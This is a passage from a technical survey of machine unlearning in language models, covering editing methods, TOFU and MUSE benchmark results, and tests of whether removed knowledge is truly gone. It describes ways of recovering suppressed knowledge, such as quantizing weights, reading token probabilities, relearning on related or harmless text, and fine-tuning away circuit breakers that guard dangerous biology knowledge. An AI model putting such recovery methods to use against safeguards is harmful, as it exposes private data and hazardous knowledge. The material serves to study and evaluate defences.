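Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. But the edit also changes the output for every other key j that overlaps with k, by (k·j)/(k·k) times the change for k. If that ratio is 0.3 for another Seattle landmark's key, the landmark's output shifts by 30 per cent of the intended change. ROME, the editing method in Meng and colleagues' paper on GPT, chooses an update that disturbs common keys less, but some overlap is hard to avoid because features share neurons.

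Editing suits corrections better than removal because it requires choosing a new value for the fact. Hochman and colleagues' finding of alternative sets of layers also suggests that the old fact may remain accessible through a different set.

PISCES, a newer method, edits whole concepts by using a sparse autoencoder to find the directions in the feed-forward weights that relate to a concept, then changing those weights. Xu and colleagues report that in tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it preserved unrelated knowledge better than the methods it was compared with, but was only modestly better at removing the concept itself. It cannot edit what the autoencoder fails to capture, and it does not change the attention weights, which can also store facts.

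### TOFU and MUSE

TOFU is one of the two main benchmarks researchers use to compare these methods. For it, Maini and colleagues (2024) generated biographies of 200 fictitious authors. A tester fine-tunes a model on all the biographies, then tries to remove the information about 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent). Because no other text mentions these people, the tester can compare the result with a model that learned only about the remaining authors.

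MUSE (Shi et al., 2024) tests unlearning on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. The model should not reproduce the removed text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should also remain useful, and the method should handle large removal requests and several requests in a row.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) tested seven methods on both benchmarks. On TOFU, when the task was to remove 10 per cent of the data, the original model gave the answers to be forgotten an average probability of 99 per cent, and a model trained without them gave 15 per cent. Gradient ascent came close to the retrained model, at 17 per cent, but lowered the usefulness score from 0.63 to 0.46. RMU kept the score at 0.62 but left the probability at 90 per cent. NPO with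 a KL penalty fell between the two, with a probability of 29 per cent and a score of 0.52.

The next table gives three of their measures on MUSE, each from 0 to 100. "Text" is how closely the model reproduces the passages it was meant to forget, "facts" is how well it answers questions about them, and "kept" is how well it answers questions about the retain set. MASC is the researchers' own method.

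| Model | News: text | News: facts | News: kept | Books: text | Books: facts | Books: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained without the data | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.3 | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0 | 0 | 41.2 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 0 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
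| RMU | 27.2 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 11.1 | 22.4 | 60.8 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| MASC | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

Unlearning aims to match a model retrained without the removed texts. Such a model still scores 32.6 on questions about the news articles, presumably because it can guess some answers or learned them from other texts. A score of 0 is therefore too low, and an observer might infer from such unusually poor answers which texts the developer removed.

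On the books, NPO with a KL penalty and MASC preserved nearly all the knowledge the model was meant to keep. On the news articles, every method either left in place much of the knowledge it was meant to remove or lost a good part of the rest. Without a retain term, both gradient ascent and NPO left the model unable to answer any of the questions.

### Newer methods and larger models

One reason for overshooting is that most methods run for a fixed number of steps. Testers save several versions of the model along the way and choose the best one afterwards. MASC (margin self-correction) instead stops by itself. At each position in a text to be forgotten, it compares the score of the original next token with the combined scores of the model's most likely alternatives. It lowers the original token's score only where it is still too high compared with the alternatives, and stops when few such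 positions remain.

Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a limit on word-for-word reproduction. If the original token has a probability of at most ρ in at least a share 1 − α of a text's T positions, then

probability of reproducing the text ≤ ρ^((1 − α)T)

with the exponent rounded up. For 50 tokens, ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, this is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The limit applies only to texts that meet the condition, whereas the stopping rule checks an average over a sample of 8 to 16 forget-set examples. It also says nothing about whether the model can state the same facts in other words, as the researchers acknowledge.

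On TOFU, MASC took about 88 seconds on one H100 chip, while the other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds. It also had the highest usefulness score, although its forgetting varied considerably between runs. Its news results were weaker. The model's score for retained knowledge fell from 54.9 to 23.1, the lowest of any method that had not collapsed, although Di Gennaro and colleagues describe retained knowledge there as sometimes slightly lower than with other methods.

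They also taught Qwen2.5 models of different sizes the TOFU biographies and then removed some of the biographies. Before unlearning, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the score for repeating answers to the original questions by about 1.9 and the score for answering reworded questions by about 1.3. After unlearning with MASC or SimNPO, models of all sizes had forgotten to a similar degree, and the larger ones had kept more of their usefulness. This is encouraging, but the models had learned these biographies in a short fine-tuning run, and facts from pretraining may behave differently.

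Xu and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to August 2026, names no method as best overall. In OpenUnlearning, which tests many methods under the same conditions, SimNPO ranked above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed memorised text more. Gradient difference scored badly on privacy because its output differed too much from a retrained model's, but it ranked higher when the testers left privacy out of the combined score.

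Some recent methods keep the loss the same but change where the update is applied. ReGLU restricts a low-rank update to directions that the model uses little on the retain set. With gradient difference as the loss, it lowered a Zephyr model's average accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer security questions to 35.1 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent for an earlier low-rank method and 25 per cent for guessing. The model kept at least 95 per cent of its general-knowledge score.

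Other researchers try to remove skills. ToolDelete lowered a model's score for using a chosen fifth of its software tools from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score on the remaining tools stayed at about 73.

### Outdated programming interfaces

Liu and colleagues applied unlearning to code models that recommend outdated functions. For example, the developers of PyTorch, a machine learning library, want programmers to replace torch.norm with torch.linalg.norm. The researchers started from 145 such pairs in eight Python libraries and took unfinished functions from public code. They had three models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights complete each function five times, and kept only the cases in which the model used the outdated call at least once. Half of these cases served as the forget set, and the other half tested whether forgetting carried over to new code.

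The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder on the new code, in per cent. "Unrelated calls" is the share of calls in other code that stayed the same, and the last column is the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a general programming test.

| Method | Outdated call | Recommended call | Unrelated calls | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9 | 20.0 | – | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0 | 4.0 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
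| Gradient difference | 5.1 | 35.8 | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| KL penalty | 3.6 | 14.4 | 68.9 | 50.6 |
| Random labels | 0.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 10.2 | 28.6 | 92.5 | 47.0 |
| NPO | 12.9 | 28.1 | 91.6 | 53.0 |
| SimNPO | 1.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 41.5 |
| PROD | 12.7 | 15.5 | 76.1 | 45.7 |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.7 | 86.2 | 43.0 | 4.3 |

PROD removes the outdated call from the original model's predictions, shares its probability among the alternatives and trains the model on the result. AdaLoRA-L edits the model to give the recommended call. This worked very reliably, but the model lost nearly all of its general programming ability. On DeepSeek-Coder, the HumanEval score fell to zero.

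Liu and colleagues judged gradient difference the best compromise, although it is one of the oldest and simplest methods. Its retain set probably explains much of its success. For each unfinished function, the set included a completion that the model itself had written without the outdated call. The retain term therefore trained the model on what to write instead, much as substitute answers do. The model may have forgotten less under NPO because the researchers set β to 1, which makes the gradient that drives forgetting shrink quickly.

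Results differed between libraries. With gradient difference, Qwen2.5-Coder still used the outdated call in 21 per cent of completions for SciPy but only 2 per cent for TensorFlow. Functions that became outdated after a model's knowledge cutoff also seemed harder to remove. In StarCoder2, the remaining rate of outdated calls was 16.0 per cent for these functions and 3.5 per cent for the others. In DeepSeek-Coder, the rates were 12.2 and 1.7 per cent. This may be because the training data presented these functions as correct and contained little about their replacements. However, the comparison included only three such functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder.

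Forgetting may not carry over to a different kind of input, although it carried over well from one piece of code to another. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both text and pictures on 250 real people, places and works. Unlearning from text alone had much less effect when a question showed a picture of the subject instead of giving its name. Unlearning from text and pictures together also worked for questions in text.

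### Filters and prompts

A developer can also control a model's input or output without changing its weights. REPLACEAPI, an earlier tool for outdated functions, keeps a list of old calls and their replacements. When the model writes an old call, the tool discards the text from that point, inserts the new call and lets the model continue. This adds delay and computation, but it cannot damage the model's other abilities.

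Prompts can have a similar effect. In a method called ICUL, the developer puts forget-set examples with altered labels before the user's question, along with correctly labelled examples from the retain set. In classification tests, this lowered the model's confidence on the targeted examples and maintained its accuracy on others. The method works through a provider's API, so customers without access to the weights can use it.

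Prompts and filters only suppress knowledge, because the model still holds everything it held before. Anyone who runs the model without them gets the old answers back, so they are useless for a model with published weights. Even on a hosted service, a filter has to recognise every wording of a question or answer it is meant to block.

Methods that train new weights can still have this weakness. O³, a method for handling a series of removal requests, trains low-rank updates and adds a detector that determines when to switch them on. If the detector misses a question, the original model answers it. Liu and colleagues' interface study and MASC also use low-rank updates, and anyone who has these updates can subtract them. A developer who publishes a model unlearned this way therefore has to merge the update into the weights first and keep the separate copy private.

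## Tests of whether the knowledge is gone

A model that answers "I don't know" after unlearning may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact and no longer state it. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce the second result by accident, as in spurious forgetting. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that separates the two cases. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could work out from general knowledge. The answer is 1948. Imagine training the same model in a world where it was 1949, and then applying the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world the model came from:

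I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the right answer. I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another. If someone can use the weights to answer such two-way questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, the weights still hold at least 0.53 bits per question, out of a possible 1.

These tests can prove that knowledge remains, but not that it is gone, because a better test might reveal knowledge that earlier ones missed. In the mildest tests, a user simply rewords a question, translates it, shows the model a picture or asks many times. Stronger tests require access to the model's token probabilities or weights.

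### Rewording the question or showing a picture

Liu and colleagues tested models that accept text and pictures. They asked about each forgotten subject using direct questions, paraphrases and questions that require two facts. A two-fact question might ask which state Taylor Swift's birthplace is in. They also replaced the subject's name with a picture. The table shows the percentage of right answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B after unlearning from text alone. The last column covers related subjects that the model was supposed to remember.

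| Method | Direct | Reworded | Two facts | Picture | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1 | 82.0 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 55.6 | 53.1 | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 52.9 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 72.6 | 70.1 |

NPO caused the most forgetting, but the model still answered half of the direct questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 35 points on direct questions, 26 on reworded ones, 17 on those requiring two facts and 12 on those with a picture. A model can guess some of the two-fact answers without the missing fact, so the score on those questions probably overstates how much knowledge remained. When the researchers also used pictures during unlearning, NPO lowered accuracy to 45.2 per cent on picture questions and 62.9 per cent on text questions.

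DPO damaged related knowledge the least, and Liu and colleagues think training on "I don't know" best balances forgetting and remembering.

Changing the language of the questions can also recover answers, as it did with Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. Deeb and Roger report that other researchers recovered information from a model unlearned in this way by changing only the format of the questions.

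### Looking beyond the first answer

A model may rank the right answer second or tenth instead of first. If it gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time, a single reply will probably miss it, but 50 replies have a 92 per cent chance of including it at least once. The tester also has to allow for lucky guesses. For example, there are eight blood types, so 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

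To make this comparison, Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models had memorised every detail. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details. To recover those details, they gave the model the start of an answer, such as "Angelina Miller's year of birth is", and considered only the letters or digits that could come next.

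For a DeepSeek model trained to reply "I don't know", choosing the most likely of these characters was usually enough. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 100, using a measure suited to each kind of detail.

| Detail | Error in the model's own answer | Error when the model must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85 | 10 |
| Year of birth | 82 | 3 |
| Postcode | 47 | 13 |
| Social insurance number | 53 | 33 |

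Training a model to answer "I don't know" therefore appears to work well on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which checks the model's answers, but poorly on this test, where the tester can read its probabilities.

Gradient ascent leaves a different trace, because it can make the right answer the least likely one. Suppose the next digit of a number is 7. A model that never saw the number might give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10 per cent. Gradient ascent pushes "7" far below that and leaves the other nine at about 11 per cent each. In one test, a model trained with gradient ascent and a KL penalty answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, which counted as perfect forgetting. Choosing the least likely characters recovered the postcodes with a score of nearly 97 per cent on a measure that counts matching characters, though the test covered only five people, with four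 wordings of each question. The same procedure recovered nothing from a model that had never seen the postcodes, so the information must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

NPO was the most resistant of the five methods, probably because it lowers an answer's probability less strongly as the answer becomes unlikely, and so doesn't make the right characters the least likely of all. It still left traces, which Hu and colleagues found by comparing the model's most likely postcodes with an equal number of random ones. With ten or more candidates, the best postcode on the model's list was always closer to the correct one than the best random guess.

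Probes of a model's internal vectors can also reveal knowledge that is missing from its answers. But a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the vectors for a particular prompt. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, although other tests show that the information is still there.

### Rounding the weights

Developers routinely round a model's weights to fewer bits, which can unintentionally undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. With the methods that included a retain term, models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits.

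The table shows how closely the models reproduced passages from the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
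| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding did not raise the score of the retrained model, which had no memorised passages to restore. It raised the gradient difference model's score for answering questions about the books from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the original model's 36.8 at 4 bits, although gradient difference had seemed to do best before rounding. The score for plain gradient ascent stayed at zero because that method had destroyed the model's ability to answer anything.

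The explanation lies in how rounding works. With N bits, each weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

so Δ is the distance between neighbouring allowed values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so the change survives. A weight near a boundary can cross it even at 4 bits, for example by moving from 12 to 14. But if the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 2 alters only 8 per cent of the rounded values at 4 bits, compared with all of them at 8 bits.

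Unlearning usually changes weights very little, because large changes would damage the rest of the model. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, one thirtieth of the rate used to pretrain Llama 3 8B. Rounding the weights to 4 bits therefore makes the unlearned model nearly identical to the rounded original.

Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, restricted to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, this lowered the 4-bit model's score for reproducing the books from 75.6 to 16.4. But with gradient difference, the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Their method was also very sensitive to its settings.

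Hu and colleagues found that rounding alone recovered few of their invented private details, and that reading the probabilities worked much better. They used different models and tested for exact strings such as postcodes, so it is unclear which difference matters. A model that fails to answer even after rounding may still hold the information.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning tests briefly train the unlearned model again. In the simplest version, the tester trains it on the forget set and measures how fast the answers return. The result is hard to interpret because the training itself teaches the answers, so a quick recovery could mean that the knowledge was still there or only that the model learns quickly.

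Deeb and Roger solve this problem by unlearning a set of facts, retraining the model on some of them and testing it on the rest. The two groups must be independent, so that nobody could infer one from the other. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man appeared in 1980. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

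One of their datasets consists of major events of the twentieth century and the years they happened. They divided it into five groups of 157 facts, used four for retraining and tested the model on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test group. The main model was Llama 3 8B. They unlearned the facts from ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method should remove a fact and not just one way of expressing it. They compared three methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers) at strengths that lowered accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5 per cent. Their measure is

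recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the test group. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods.

Guessing inflates the recovery rate somewhat. If the original model scores 80 per cent and the unlearned model scores 70.4 per cent, the recovery rate is 88 per cent. If guessing alone scores 25 per cent, the unlearned model has recovered about 83 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing. Unlearning therefore hid most of the knowledge instead of removing it.

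Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning of the historical events until accuracy on other knowledge dropped to 25 per cent, but retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the test group. Researchers have also recovered hazardous knowledge after unlearning.

The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, about what guessing would give. After RMU, it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model fictitious facts, as TOFU does, overestimate how well a method would remove what a model learned in pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger used only one such dataset, and retraining did recover the information in an earlier version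 that accidentally contained some names twice with different birthdays.

As a check on the test, the researchers also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its accuracy on the test group reached at most 31.2 per cent, which is close to guessing among four options, so learning the facts used for retraining did little to help it answer questions about the others.

Second, they built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They taught it the dates by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the dates by changing only the second half, so the first half kept what it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining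 on some facts might not expose the others.

### Relearning from harmless text

A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can accidentally restore unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends more on whether the fine-tuning data and the unlearned data share sentence structure than on whether they share subject matter, which was the explanation in earlier work.

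The researchers unlearned ten of TOFU's fictitious authors from a Llama 2 model until it no longer gave their names. One target question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in. The second contained questions in the same form as the target questions, but about the names of different authors.

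After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set brought back no names, although the set contained them. A few steps on the second set did bring names back. The pattern was similar for NPO and for SCRUB, another unlearning method. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but all of them then came back. The two sets differ in direction as well as sentence structure. The first gives a name and asks for a fact, while the second, like the target questions, gives facts and asks for a name. This difference may explain some of the effect.

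To explain the result, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. They measured

loss ratio = average training penalty on the template / average training penalty on the name

and found that it rose during unlearning. The model was suppressing the repeated phrase more than the name. Fine-tuning on answers with the same phrase restored it, and the name followed.

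The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The loss ratio then approached 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the second set no longer brought back any names. The model also retained more information about the remaining authors.

They also re-examined an earlier benchmark whose results had suggested that the subject matter of the retraining text affected how much knowledge returned. In that benchmark, the models were trained for more steps on some sets of text than on others. With equal training, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much Harry Potter knowledge as text about Harry Potter. Deeb and Roger's facts also share a question format, so restored patterns may account for some of the recovery in their test, but the years themselves still had to come from the weights.

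### Which methods hold up best

Methods should be compared by how much knowledge a model has after retraining, not by how much it gains. A model that fell to 30 per cent accuracy and recovered to 60 would gain more than one that fell to 50 and recovered to 65, but the second would end up with more of the forgotten knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that had forgotten equally well before retraining. Under Deeb and Roger's test, adding its method consistently lowered accuracy after retraining.

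Even accuracy after retraining can overstate how much knowledge survived if unlearning has broken the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent reduced one model's general accuracy to 26 per cent, and retraining raised it to 55 per cent. Part of what looked like recovered knowledge was therefore the model regaining its ability to answer at all. On several other models, the most knowledge returned after retraining with the methods that had looked best beforehand.

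An unlearning method can score well at first but do worse after the model is retrained on the forgotten data. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score for forgetting and usefulness of 0.97 out of 1 when removing 1 per cent of TOFU's authors, compared with 0.83 for the next best method and 0.64 for NPO, but its performance fell after one pass of retraining on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resisted such retraining better than gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to answer "I don't know", though less well than a model retrained without the data. Both tests retrain on the forgotten facts, so they measure how quickly the answers return rather than how much knowledge remained hidden in the model.

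Among the older methods, NPO has the best record on tests of answers and probabilities, but retraining on similar questions and rounding both undo much of its effect. Training on "I don't know" damages other knowledge less, but someone who can read the probabilities can recover most of what it hides. None of these experiments runs every test on every method, so they don't show which method is best overall.

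### Side effects

Unlearning can replace a true answer with a false one. Liu and colleagues give the example of Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading, Pennsylvania. After unlearning with low-rank updates, some models answered "Lancaster", "Philadelphia" or "South America". When unlearning adjusted all the weights, models more often said they did not know. This single example does not show how common such false answers are.

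Damage to related knowledge is easier to measure. In Liu and colleagues' table, accuracy on related subjects fell by between 11 and 19 points. Adjusting all the weights removed more of the targeted knowledge than low-rank updates did, but lowered accuracy on related subjects by a further 5 to 9 points. This damage may not show up on general tests. With low-rank updates and text alone, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on related subjects by 11 points, while scores on most of the ten general benchmarks changed by less than 3 points. The largest drop, on science questions, was about 6 points.

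The damage can accumulate when a company handles one request after another. The researchers who introduced MUSE in 2024 reported that the methods they tested could not sustainably handle successive requests. If each request reduced a model's remaining accuracy by 2 per cent, 20 requests would reduce it by about a third in total. Later training can also reverse earlier removals, as the experiments with harmless data show. Xu and colleagues therefore treat persistence, whether a removal lasts through later updates, as a separate thing to test.

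### Do benchmarks overstate success?

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and misleading at worst. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent measured success using separate sets of questions about forgotten and retained material. Nearly half used one of five benchmarks.

One of their objections is that the two sets are largely unrelated, while real users ask questions that involve both, such as a comparison between a forgotten author and a remembered one. The researchers found that even a loose connection between the two sets could reveal supposedly forgotten information or make the model fail on things it should have kept. They used only ordinary English questions on the benchmark's own subject, so these failures did not require a determined attacker.

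The other objection is that developers can fit a method to the test questions. Some benchmarks use only those questions to define what a model should forget, and provide no separate set for the final evaluation. Developers can then train a model to recognise the test instead of removing the knowledge.

Thaker and colleagues accept that small changes in wording affect all tests of language models, but point out that this matters more in tests of unlearning, because a single leaked answer can violate someone's privacy, while a few lost points on an ordinary test do little harm. They also found that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to such changes. The creators of several benchmarks had warned about these limits, but many later researchers ignored the warnings. The results from rounding and retraining support the criticism, since models with good scores often held most of the knowledge.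 A benchmark is still useful for ruling out a method that fails even its direct questions.

### When suppression may be enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal. Making information sufficiently hard to reach could be enough. Users of a hosted chatbot cannot round its weights, retrain it or read its internal vectors, so a company could reasonably ignore tests that require such access. On this view, a model that reliably refuses to state someone's address protects that person, even if the address is still in the weights.

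It is hard to show that the refusal is reliable. Users can still reword questions, upload pictures and ask repeatedly, and no tester can try every prompt. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can undo the suppression. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider could reject training data about a forgotten person, but could hardly reject every harmless dataset that shares a sentence pattern with the forgotten material. The provider may also undo the suppression by rounding the weights to save money.

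The defence therefore works best for a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune, if the company tests the exact version it serves and repeats the tests after each update. It does not work for published weights, which anyone can round or retrain. It also would not satisfy the Munich court in the GEMA case, which treated lyrics memorised in the weights as copies in their own right.

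## Why removal fails, and designs that make it easier

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to remove unwanted knowledge, not just suppress it, but unlearning methods rarely remove what a model learned in pretraining. They fail mostly because of how models store and use knowledge, so a better loss function may not solve the problem. Several research groups therefore try to control what a model learns during training, or which weights store it.

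### No reliable place to edit

The weights that hold a fact are also used for other facts, so unlearning tends to damage related knowledge, as it did in tests by Liu and colleagues. Changing only the weights that matter for one fact would limit the damage. Causal tracing seemed to identify those weights, and Meng and colleagues used it to choose which layer to change in their editing method, ROME.

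Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing is a good guide. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one to the layers whose vectors restored the right answer. They then used ROME to make the model give a false answer instead, editing one layer at a time, and measured

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

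where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

Hase and colleagues found that edits do not work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact, although they should if editing worked by overwriting the stored fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

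ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to other layers still changed the answer. An edit can evidently override a fact without touching the layer where tracing finds it.

The researchers also tried variants of the task, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were clearly related to editing success in only one variant, where the edit makes the model give the right answer even when noise obscures the subject's name. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success much better. A developer who wants to delete a fact therefore cannot rely on tracing to find the weights to change, and a successful edit is poor evidence that the old fact is gone.

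### Blocked routes

Most unlearning methods train a model to stop producing certain text. Interrupting the model's recall of a fact is enough to achieve this, and it disturbs the rest of the model less than erasing the fact would. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

Relearning tests support this view. Yoon and colleagues restored deleted names by training a model on other people's names. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for finished models. Circuit breaking trains small added updates so that the vectors for harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. When the researchers fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly failed and the models again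 answered questions about dangerous biology. The Wikipedia text did not cover that subject, so the knowledge must have come from the weights.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a perfectly deleted fact may be easy to work out from those that remain. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, study this problem with invented families. Suppose a model holds these four facts, and someone wants it to forget the first:

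| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| T | Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross |
| A | Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross |
| B | Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross |
| C | Xavier Ross's wife is Camila Flores |

Two rules connect them:

- If X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.
- If X's wife is Y, then Y's husband is X.

Deleting T alone achieves little, because A and B together imply it. Deleting T and B also fails, because C implies B, which together with A implies T. The model has to forget either T and A, or T, B and C. Both sets are minimal, meaning T would follow again if the model kept any one member.

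Wu and colleagues call a fact k deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K is everything the model held before unlearning, U is what it has forgotten, R is the set of rules, and Ω is every fact that anyone can derive from what is left. Each method gets two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

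Suppose the model held ten facts, and a method removed T, B and one unrelated fact. The method has removed half of the first minimal set and two thirds of the second, so recall is 67 per cent. Six of the seven facts outside the second set remain, so accuracy is 86 per cent. The target still follows from A and C, so the removal offers no protection despite a recall of 67 per cent.

The researchers trained four models, from Phi-1.5 to Llama 3 8B, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details of 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules. They tested gradient ascent, NPO, Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method and task vectors, which subtract a weight change learned from the unwanted data. All four methods could remove a single target fact with little other damage. However, attempts to remove it deeply either erased more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts or left much of the minimal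 set in place. Results were better in the larger models.

The rules don't always hold in real life. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so a real observer could only make a good guess. Real knowledge also has far more connections than a family tree of 100 people. Even in this small world, the search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Someone has to choose among them, and the choice affects other people. For example, a company might have to make its model forget who Wyatt's father is to protect Camila's privacy.

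*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes searching backwards from the target for the facts that support it and removing only some of them. The method depends on finding those facts, which is harder when they concern a real person rather than an invented family.

Removing the supporting facts is not enough either, because a model may also store the conclusion separately. *Behemoth* (2026) reports an experiment with statements such as "Mary works at Acme Corp", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Including the third, implied kind of statement reduced the number of people the model could learn accurately by a third, to about 80,000. Deriving these statements from the other two kinds would have taken little extra space, since the links between companies and towns take up only about 40,000 bits in total, so the model apparently stored many of the conclusions as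 separate facts. A complete removal would have to deal with both the stored conclusion and the ways of deriving it.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Users can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov and other researchers argued in 2024 that this limits every removal method.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on models whose training text contained little about dangerous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the models answered well.

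Circuit breaking did better in this test because it also interferes with how a model processes such text in the prompt. Models with this protection often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked against someone who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long technical paper that a capable model could explain step by step. A company could also use this weakness by running a model without the dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a specialised database only for users it trusts.

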